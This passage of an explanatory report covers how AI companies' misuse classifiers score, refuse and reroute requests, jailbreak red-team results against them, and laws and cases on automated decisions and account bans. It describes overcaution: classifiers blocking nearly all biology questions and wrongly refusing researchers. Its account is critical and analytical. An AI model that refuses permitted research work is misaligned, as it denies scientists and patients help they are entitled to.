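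*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter, which screens exchanges with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing its answer. The probe therefore adds almost no computation, and it scores every exchange continuously as the answer appears.

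If the probe's score exceeds a first threshold, the system passes the exchange to a second classifier, a small language model that Anthropic trained for this purpose. The final score combines both checks:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds, so positive numbers point towards harm and negative ones away from it. The final score combines the two, with slightly more weight on the probe, so if the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 0.4. If the final score is too high, the system refuses the request or cuts the answer off. One spurious spike in the score could stop a harmless answer halfway, so the researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens (words or parts of words).

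OpenAI uses a broader first check, a fast classifier that determines only whether the content is related to biology, according to a company description quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor design, OpenAI also has a slower model that reasons about cases selected by smaller classifiers. This model sometimes runs separately from the conversation to avoid delaying the answer. If it finishes after the user has read the answer, it can't block that answer, but its result can inform a later decision about the account.

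When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. The user sees a notice about the switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar procedure for two later models, with some exceptions. For example, requests that try to extract the model's internal reasoning get no answer from either model. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes back, so one false flag can also affect later answers.

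The developer also trains the main model to refuse, and the filter is a second layer of protection in case that training fails. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of an OpenAI model. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. Versions with the full safeguards refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without the classifiers.

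### Why the first threshold can be loose

Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerous. The table compares four ways of screening them, with invented error rates.

| Filter | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Requests the strong check reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check alone, strict threshold | 60 | 500 | 0 |
| Cheap check alone, loose threshold | 98 | 55,000 | 0 |
| Strong check alone | 97 | 500 | 1,000,000 |
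| Cheap check with loose threshold, then strong check | 95 | 495 | about 55,100 |

On its own, the lightweight check must either miss 40 dangerous requests or refuse 55,000 harmless ones. Adding a strong check makes it possible to use the loose threshold without refusing all 55,000, because flagged requests go to the strong check instead of being refused immediately. The strong check clears 99.1% of the harmless requests it receives, and the combined filter stops nearly as many dangerous requests as it would if the strong check read every request.

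The two requests that the first check misses never reach the second check, so it can't catch them, however accurate it is. Developers therefore set the first check's threshold low enough to catch nearly all the known attacks they have collected, but new attacks may not resemble these.

Of the 590 requests that the last filter stops, 495 are harmless, so its precision is only 16%. That may be acceptable for refusals. If the company closed an account after every refusal, about five out of six closures would be wrong.

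Anthropic's measured rates follow the same pattern. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so roughly one in 110 escalated requests was refused.

### False refusal rates and computing costs

Anthropic presented its first version of these filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The name refers to a written "constitution" of allowed and forbidden content, which the company used to generate training examples. One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic estimated from a sample of 1,000 real exchanges that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

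Cunningham and colleagues compared a version of this older design with three newer ones. They paid people to attack each system and counted the serious weaknesses, meaning methods that extracted detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
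| One check that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. In the third system, the first check cost about a third as much as the second and passed about 10% of traffic to it, so the first check accounted for 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.10), or about 77%, of the system's cost. Replacing it with a nearly free probe removed most of the remaining cost. If the original system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, 3.5% of that would be about 0.8%, which agrees with the roughly 1% that *Exstill* attributes to Anthropic.

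The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. They had set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection, so the threshold may explain much of the difference from 2025. Two of the newer systems refused less than the final one. The security result is also uncertain, because the figure of 0.5 is based on a single serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts.

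The 0.05% figure is the share of all requests refused, including any dangerous ones. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, it is also an approximate upper limit on the false refusal rate. The researchers measured it in December 2025 by running the filter in the background on real traffic.

If all these refusals fell on 1% of users, and those users each sent as many requests as the average user, one in 20 of their requests would be refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, tested on its own, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. A biologist would therefore learn little from the overall rate about how often their own requests would be refused.

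Fable 5 had much broader filters, covering cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). At its launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to the weaker model. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of requests, because a session can contain many requests. If flags were independent, a flag rate of 0.26% per request would affect about 5% of 20-request sessions.

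In a September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones, and moving a threshold alone could not achieve both improvements.

### Who is wrongly blocked

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic expected many false positives but preferred them to risking a catastrophe or withholding the model from everyone for weeks or months. The classifier blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless.

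The comparison of harms used for bans can also explain this margin. If answering one dangerous request is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the company should refuse whenever the chance that a request is dangerous is above about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all the requests it refuses near that threshold will be harmless.

But the calculation treats each refusal as a small, separate loss. A virologist who gets refusals every day has in effect lost the tool, and patients may also suffer if the refusals slow the search for a treatment. Dangerous and useful research can also involve the same steps. Anthropic mentions live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and captopril, a blood pressure drug developed from components of snake venom.

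In August 2026, after rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the same percentage for medical and biology questions with Fable 5.1, probably describing the same improvement. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

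Security researchers have a similar problem, because a program that exploits a flaw can be used to show that the flaw needs repair or to break into someone's computer. On Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic lets users scan source code for flaws but may switch models when they ask for a working exploit or a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system. Its billing rules suggest that the filter makes more mistakes in cybersecurity than in biology, distillation and the development of advanced AI models. When the filter blocks a request before any answer appears, Anthropic charges for it in those three areas, where it says its false positive rates are lowest, but not in cybersecurity. A biologist can therefore be charged for a request that the filter wrongly blocked.

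A company can also delay a model until its filters improve. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slower development of the most advanced AI. He also disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. He explained that the misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

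In June, Anthropic compensated for an imprecise classifier by blocking almost a whole subject. By November, it was holding back models instead. Amodei's explanation does not make clear whether the classifiers missed too many dangerous requests or blocked too many harmless ones.

### Wider access for verified users

AI companies increasingly offer blocked abilities to people whose identity and work they have checked. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply for Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program or the Cyber Verification Program.

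OpenAI also limits its specialised security model to authorised security researchers, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* directs applicants to a programme called Daybreak. For life sciences, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards.

Verifying users changes the base rate of dangerous requests. Suppose a classifier is 500 times as likely to flag a dangerous request as a harmless one. If one request in 10,000 from the general public is dangerous, a flagged request has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the rate among verified laboratories is one in a million, the chance is 0.05%. The company can then use a higher threshold for the laboratories without taking a greater risk per answered request.

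Human review is also practical here because one decision about an organisation covers thousands of requests. The reviewer can check facts that are unavailable to the classifier, such as whether the laboratory exists and what it works on. However, students, independent researchers and small firms may find it harder to qualify than large companies. Even a verified organisation can have a stolen password or a malicious employee, so its requests still need some monitoring.

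For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic also considers "a range of account trust signals" from ordinary users. This could spare established customers some false refusals. But if a history of flags lowers trust in an account, a few early mistakes by the classifier could make later ones more likely.

### From refusals to action against an account

A refusal prevents the harm an answer could have done. Closing the account mainly stops future requests that the filter would miss. If a filter misses 5% of dangerous requests, someone who makes 100 serious attempts will get about five answers. Persistent attempts can therefore justify action against an account even when the filter has blocked every attempt the company knows about.

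Anthropic's safeguards partly depend on noticing such persistence. When it launched Fable 5, the company wrote that preventing every general method of defeating the filters was probably impossible. It aimed to make any remaining methods slow and costly enough that it could detect them before people used them on a large scale. It began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days to find attacks spread over many requests and identify false positives.

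However, the number of flags is poor evidence of persistence. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and a malicious user's conversation has a 50% chance of triggering a flag, while a harmless user's has a 1% chance. A flagged conversation then multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by 50.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the user is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| One flagged conversation | 50 | 0.5% |
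| Three flagged conversations with independent causes | 125,000 | 93% |
| Three flags in one conversation, all with the same cause | about 50 | 0.5% |

A company that counted the last case as three separate offences would be almost certain about a user who is almost certainly harmless.

Flags in the same conversation often share a cause. Anthropic warns that if someone switches back to the stronger model, the original request may trigger the filter again because it is still part of the conversation. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so a document the user didn't write can cause a flag. When a request fails, Anthropic suggests editing it and trying again. An honest user who follows this advice may get several flags in a few minutes, and an account rule that punished them for it would be unfair.

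Flags from separate conversations aren't always independent evidence. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays a complaint from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, that Anthropic's programming tool switched from Fable 5 to the weaker model at the start of essentially every session, even when he had typed only "hello!". This is one user's report, published by a little-known site, and the cause is unclear. If the report is accurate, 50 sessions would have produced about 50 flags and no evidence of bad intent.

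A user's profession can also be the common cause of flags that look independent. If a virologist's ordinary work triggers the filter in 60% of conversations, and a malicious user triggers it in 50%, another flag is slightly more typical of the virologist. The multiplier of 50 applies only when the company knows nothing else about the user.

Before considering a ban, a company could group flags by conversation, file and subject, and count each group once. It could also give more weight to flags from different kinds of check. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a language-model classifier overlapped less than those of two language-model classifiers. A single job or document is also less likely to explain flags for unrelated dangers, such as malware one week and nerve agents the next.

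A person should then read the conversations, including the parts that the filter didn't flag. This takes far less work than reviewing every refusal, because a small share of users is likely to have several unrelated flags. If the reviewer finds ordinary virology, the company can invite the laboratory to apply for verified access. If the reviewer finds someone returning to the same dangerous goal after each refusal, closing the account is justified. Until the review is finished, the company can route the account's requests to a weaker model.

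## What the law says about decisions without human review

Most of the main laws on automated decisions in the European Union, Britain and the United States regulate when a person has to be involved, and a few also require evidence that the software is accurate. None sets a score above which software may act alone. Several of these laws changed in 2025 and 2026, and some of the new duties have not taken effect yet.

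### The EU's general rule

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

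The GDPR doesn't define human involvement. EU data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 guidelines that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. A doctor who signs off on denying an insurance claim in 1.2 seconds, as happened at Cigna, would be unlikely to meet that standard.

Dutch courts applied the rule to accounts in two cases. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and said its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review was little more than symbolic. In July 2024 a lower court in Amsterdam ruled against X, which had automatically made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder to find. The court considered the effect significant because he used the account professionally. If making such an account harder to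 find falls under Article 22, closing one should too. A chatbot's refusal of a single request usually would not fall under it.

The rule is stricter for fingerprints and faces. The GDPR treats biometric data used to identify someone as a special category, so a company needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest before it may let software alone make decisions based on that data. Police work falls under a separate EU directive, which prohibits purely automated decisions that seriously affect people unless a law authorises them and gives people at least the right to human intervention.

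In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that an early compromise draft by the member states dropped this proposal. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament has yet to adopt its own (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects Parliament to do so in February 2027. The present Article 22 stays in force until the two sides agree.

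### When the score is already the decision

A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having another firm compute the score it acts on. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which would not explain in detail how it had arrived at the score.

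The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract, in the wording that the law firm Michalsons quotes. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that only the lender had made a decision. Otherwise neither firm could have given the applicant a useful explanation, since the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

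The ruling could apply to companies that sell classifiers. If a platform closes every account that a supplier's software scores above 0.996, it draws strongly on the score, and the supplier may need its own exception under Article 22. The ruling's effect is less clear when a moderator sees the score before the platform acts, because a court can't tell from a high rate of agreement with the score whether the moderator is really reviewing the accounts.

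In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving them a complicated formula is not enough. The owner of a banned account would presumably need to know which behaviour counted against them, and a notice like "our systems detected a violation" leaves that out.

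### Error rates and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online services, and it has applied in full since February 2024. It allows platforms to remove posts and suspend accounts automatically, but regulates what they must disclose and what happens afterwards.

Under Article 17, a service that suspends or closes an account because of its owner's content must give reasons, including whether it used automated means. Article 20 requires online platforms to let users complain for free for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Some of Meta's users told the Oversight Board that they were refused within moments, which would be hard to reconcile with this rule if they were in the EU. The wording would still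 allow software to draft an answer that an employee approves. If the complaint fails, the user can turn to an independent dispute settlement body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly reports on automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and "possible rate of error". The largest platforms must report twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language, which could reveal a classifier that works well in English but badly in Maltese. But the Act sets no maximum error rate and doesn't define the term, so Meta's two figures, about 9% of Facebook removals and less than 0.1% of all content, could both count as error rates.

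Small companies are exempt from many of these duties. The complaint rules cover only platforms that spread users' content to the public, so they may not help someone who loses access to a private AI chatbot. That person would have to rely on the GDPR.

### Two people for a biometric match

The EU's AI Act has the strictest requirement for human review. Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, in which software compares people with a database without their active involvement, for example through a street camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

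Member states can waive the second-person requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if their law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these settings can lead to detention. The requirement doesn't cover one-to-one checks such as unlocking a door, and it probably doesn't cover an ordinary tenprint search either, because the person gives the prints knowingly.

The Act requires two people to verify a result "separately", but it doesn't require the agency to hide the first person's answer from the second. Its introductory text suggests that a log showing both verifications may be enough. The examiners who confirmed the false match to Brandon Mayfield also checked the print one after another, and each knew the earlier result.

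This rule is not in force yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group of systems that includes remote biometric identification. A narrower rule has applied since February 2025. When police use live face recognition in public places, they may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output.

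### Britain's move from prohibition to safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act's sixth set of commencement regulations (2026) brought the new rules into force on 5 February 2026. The UK regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), described the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy).

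The UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A company may now make significant decisions this way without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions, but it must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The older, stricter rules still apply to special categories of data. These include biometric data used to identify people, so a British company has more freedom to ban someone based on a spam score than on a face match.

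The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026) explains what the regulator would accept as meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data and be able to change the outcome, and all this has to happen before the decision takes effect. Designing the system doesn't count, so a platform can't argue that a person was involved because an engineer chose the threshold. Spot checks don't count either. If a moderator checks one ban in 20, the other 19 are still solely automated.

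Losing an account may matter little to one person but deprive another of an income. If a platform can't reliably tell these people apart, the ICO's guidance also wants it to apply the safeguards to everyone, even if it considers most bans trivial.

A simple rule that a human has set, such as refusing a type of payment card, may not count as a decision by the system. A limit on how many posts an account can make per minute looks a little like such a rule, but a classifier that weighs dozens of signals about the account's owner is clearly evaluating a person.

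The guidance separately defines "human intervention" as a review someone requests after an automated decision. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says companies must respond within a month, or up to three months if the request is complex. The reviewer should see the original data and any new evidence from the person. If reviewers regularly change contested decisions, the company should look for a fault in the system, as Meta should have done sooner with the Colombian police cartoon.

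Ministers can change parts of the British system by regulation, including what counts as meaningful human involvement, if both houses of Parliament approve. The regulator, the ICO, became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026 (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In November it still described its code of practice on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming (ICO, 2026).

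### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. California has come closest, with regulations under its consumer privacy act. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part about significant decisions.

The regulations cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, a business must tell people before using the software, explain the decision on request and usually let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. For some decisions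 about hiring, admissions and work assignments, it also doesn't have to offer one if the technology works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

Significant decisions are those about lending, housing, education, work and health care, so the rules do not cover an ordinary social media ban. They probably cover a delivery company's suspension of a driver's account, because work by independent contractors is included.

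### Whether a machine match can replace a person's look

US courts have considered a question very close to the one about lights-out matching. Google compares uploaded files with known images of child sexual abuse. No law requires it to search for these images, but it must report any it finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. According to the D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, a Google employee or contractor sometimes confirms the match first, and sometimes the software sends the report without human review.

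The centre passes reports to the police, who may want to open the file. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires a warrant for a search, but it restricts the government, not companies such as Google. Under the "private search" doctrine, police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, so if a Google employee has looked at the picture, an officer may look too. The courts had to decide whether police may also open the file without a warrant when only software has compared it.

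In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a man's email attachments with images that employees had classified earlier. Nobody at Google or the national centre opened the attachments, but a police officer did and then described them in detail to obtain warrants. The court threw out the conviction, ruling that the officer had gone further than Google. Google's report had given only a general category, and the officer learned what the pictures showed by opening them.

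The Second Circuit reached the same view in *United States v. Maher* (2024) about a file from a Gmail account. A Google employee had seen the original image at some point, but only a computer had examined Maher's copy. Bloomberg Law's *Child-Porn Image-Matching Search Flouts Constitution, Court Says* (2024) reports that the court still allowed the evidence. The court accepted that the police had acted in good faith, since the law was unsettled when they opened the file.

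The Fourth Circuit joined this side in March 2026 in the case of Nico Lowers, who had stored files on Google Drive. Judge Thacker compared a private account to a filing cabinet, in which people can expect privacy. The Sixth Circuit had taken the other side in *United States v. Miller* (2020), holding that a reliable hash match leaves so little doubt about a file that opening it is not a new search. The Eleventh Circuit agreed with that result in July 2026, in the case of a man named Brillhart.

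| Case | May police open a file that only software has matched? | What happened to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Miller (2020) | Yes | Court admitted it |
| Wilson (2021) | No, they need a warrant | Court excluded it |
| Maher (2024) | No, they need a warrant | Court admitted it |
| Lowers (2026) | No, they need a warrant | Court admitted it |
| Brillhart (2026) | Yes | Court admitted it |

The disagreement is only partly about accuracy, because an officer can learn less from a match that is almost certainly right than from the picture itself. Even on the stricter view, police can use the match to ask a judge for a warrant. Following the Lowers case, Lexipol, a company that advises police, tells officers that a match may support probable cause but doesn't authorise them to open the file. In the terms used for fingerprints, courts that take this view accept an automatic match as a referral.

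The reasoning in Miller depends on the picture matching one that a person has already judged, so it wouldn't easily extend to a classifier's prediction that a new picture shows abuse, however high the score.

None of this stops Google from closing an account on a match alone. The stricter rulings give companies a reason to have an employee view a file before reporting it, since police can then open the file without waiting for a warrant. The employee might also catch some false matches before the police get involved.

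### Rite Aid's face matching

In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, filed a complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over false face recognition matches. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. When the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees, who might follow the customer, search them, order them to leave or call the police.

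According to the complaint, the software produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, it sent more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country, all for the same database entry. If the alerts had all been correct, one person would have visited about 26 stores a day. In another case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

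The complaint blamed Rite Aid more than the algorithm. It alleged that the company had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, had enrolled blurry pictures from security cameras and employees' phones, and had not kept track of false matches. It also alleged that alerts generally didn't show the match score, so employees couldn't tell a weak match from a strong one. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had used the technology only in a pilot, which it had ended years before.

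The settlement bars Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and requires it to delete the pictures and the algorithms it built from them. If it later uses any automated biometric security system, it has to test the system's accuracy, tell people when it enrols them or acts against them, investigate their complaints and shut the system down if it can't control the risks. The order binds only Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in October 2025, but it still indicates what the FTC may consider an unfair practice.

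Employees received every alert and decided how to respond. A law limited to solely automated decisions might therefore not have covered the case, although the employees knew nothing about the customer except that the software had flagged them.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect benefit fraud. The state had spent about $47 million on the system and cut the agency's staff by roughly a third. For nearly two years, MiDAS could flag a case and issue a finding of fraud without an employee looking at it.

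The software compared what claimants had reported with records from employers and other sources. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, or the software classified the answers as unsatisfactory, it issued a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, so the software issued fraud findings against people who had never seen the questionnaire.

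One source of false suspicion was how MiDAS averaged wages. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the system could spread the total evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earned $9,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives about $692 for every week, so the person appears to have worked throughout and hidden it, even though the employer's report and the claim were both accurate.

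The agency could demand the benefits back, plus interest and a fine of up to four times the amount. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. To collect, the state took tax refunds and part of people's wages. Some of them went bankrupt.

The agency later reviewed the findings. In a first group of 22,427 automatic ones, 93% turned out to be wrong. The full review produced these figures:

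| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

The difference suggests that employees prevented some errors, though they may also have received different kinds of cases. Nearly half of the findings they took part in were still wrong. If they worked from the same averaged wages and unanswered questionnaires, they had little information they could use to correct the software.

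In 2017, the agency settled a federal lawsuit over the system, *Zynda v. Arwood*, and agreed to review past cases and not to let software alone decide whether someone had committed fraud. In another federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, the Sixth Circuit ruled at an early stage in 2019 that officials were not immune from the claim that they had violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process. If the allegations were true, they had taken people's property without proper notice or a chance to be heard.

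The main case for compensation was *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action that claimants brought in Michigan state court in 2015. The state first argued that they had sued too late, which the Michigan Supreme Court rejected in 2019. It then argued that it could not be made to pay damages, which the court rejected in 2022 by four votes to three. That October, nine years after the system started, the state agreed to pay $20 million. It had already refunded about $21 million.

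### A person before the action, a person on appeal, or proof of accuracy

| Rule | Person before the action | Person on appeal | Evidence of accuracy | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | No specific test | Yes |
| Digital Services Act | No | Yes, at least as supervisor | Published indicators, no minimum | Yes |
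| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two people, with exceptions | Not in this rule | Provider must declare accuracy | From 2 December 2027 |
| UK GDPR | Mainly for special categories of data | Yes | No specific test | Yes |
| California | No | Yes, as an alternative to an opt-out | For some work and education decisions | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| Rite Aid order | No | Company must investigate complaints | Testing before and during use | Binds only Rite Aid |

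For account bans, EU and British law differ less in practice than in wording. A platform in the EU can argue that automatic bans are necessary to carry out its contract with users, because it can't keep the service usable if people have to check millions of spam accounts first. That argument is fairly strong for accounts created in bulk an hour ago but much weaker for an old business account, which the platform could freeze instead. If the argument succeeds, the owner can still appeal to a person, which is roughly the same protection as in Britain.

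An appeal helps only people who find out about the decision in time. MiDAS findings could be appealed too, but many claimants learned of them when the state took their tax refunds. Human review before the action doesn't depend on the victim noticing the decision, which is a good reason to require it where the loss is hard to undo. But Rite Aid's employees and Michigan's caseworkers were also involved before the action, and they often had only the software's output to go on.

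Requirements to prove accuracy would address that weakness, but they are the least developed part of the law. The DSA makes platforms publish an error rate but doesn't limit how high it can be, and the appeal rules in Britain and California set no limit either. An organization using a system as inaccurate as MiDAS could meet those appeal rules if it notified people properly and had someone with the authority to reverse the system's findings read their replies.

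## How thresholds are tested before use and audited afterwards

Few laws require proof that an automatic decision is accurate, but forensic bodies have written detailed instructions for obtaining that proof. The most specific are in OSAC 2026-S-1051, the proposed standard that also covers latent print leads. Version 1.0 dates from August 2026 and still has "Draft" in its heading. OSAC has approved it for its Registry and encourages laboratories to use it now, but will submit it to a standards organisation, so the text may change. Nearly all its provisions on automatic decisions are recommendations.

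### What OSAC recommends

OSAC wants an agency to validate its procedure and document its rates of false and missed matches before software accepts or rejects tenprint matches by threshold. The test prints should resemble the agency's normal work and come from both people who are on file and people who are not. The agency should have ground truth where possible, and otherwise confirm the answers with another biometric, such as a face.

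The British Forensic Science Regulator's *Validation* (2020) gives guidance on replacing the search algorithm in the UK's police fingerprint system. It requires testers to collect the known matches from known donors rather than take them from automatic matching or examiners' comparisons. If testers used pairs that an older matcher had found, they would leave out the pairs that matchers tend to miss, and the new software would look better than it is. The guidance also requires "nearest non-match" prints, which come from different people but look unusually alike. For a classifier, the equivalent would be harmless messages that resemble violations, such as a victim's message quoting a threat.

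OSAC recommends evaluating the thresholds every year once the system is running, partly by checking how decisions vary with the score. For example, if examiners confirmed all 4,000 candidates at the top of the review band, the share of wrong candidates there is probably below 0.075%, and the agency could consider a lower threshold for automatic matches. Nobody looks at the prints in matches above the threshold, so the agency can find errors there only by examining random samples, which OSAC also recommends.

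Auditors need a log to draw these samples from. OSAC wants the log to record the score and rank of every candidate, the decision by the examiner or the system, and which candidates each examiner viewed. A record of views would also be valuable on a platform, because it would show whether a moderator had opened the conversation before confirming a ban.

| OSAC's recommendation | How well it carries over to classifiers |
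|---|---|
| Validation with documented error rates | Well for factual questions; for others, it measures agreement with reviewers |
| Yearly evaluation of thresholds | Too infrequent where users change their behaviour within days |
| Log of scores and decisions | Well, if the log also records the model version and the wording of the rule |
| Random samples | Well, though messages are harder to judge than tenprints |
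| Attention to hits with low scores and non-hits with high ones | Only where someone has made a second decision |

The last recommendation needs adapting for software that acts on a threshold, because such software never produces a hit with a low score. Mismatches between score and decision arise when a person or another rule has made the decision. A platform could review accounts that moderators banned despite low scores, and accounts with high scores whose owners won their appeals.

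### Withdrawing human review in stages

An agency can start with full human review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. The FBI did this when it introduced RISC, the mobile watchlist search that gives officers a red, yellow or green answer. During the rollout, fingerprint staff rechecked every transaction after the officer had received the answer, so the review caused no delay but didn't protect anyone from a wrong answer.

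These checks had found no false positives in answers to portable devices, but the FBI's *Privacy Impact Assessment* does not give the number of cases checked. Finding no errors in 300 searches for people who were not on file would be compatible with a false positive rate of 1%, whereas finding none in 300,000 would mean the rate could be at most about 0.001%.

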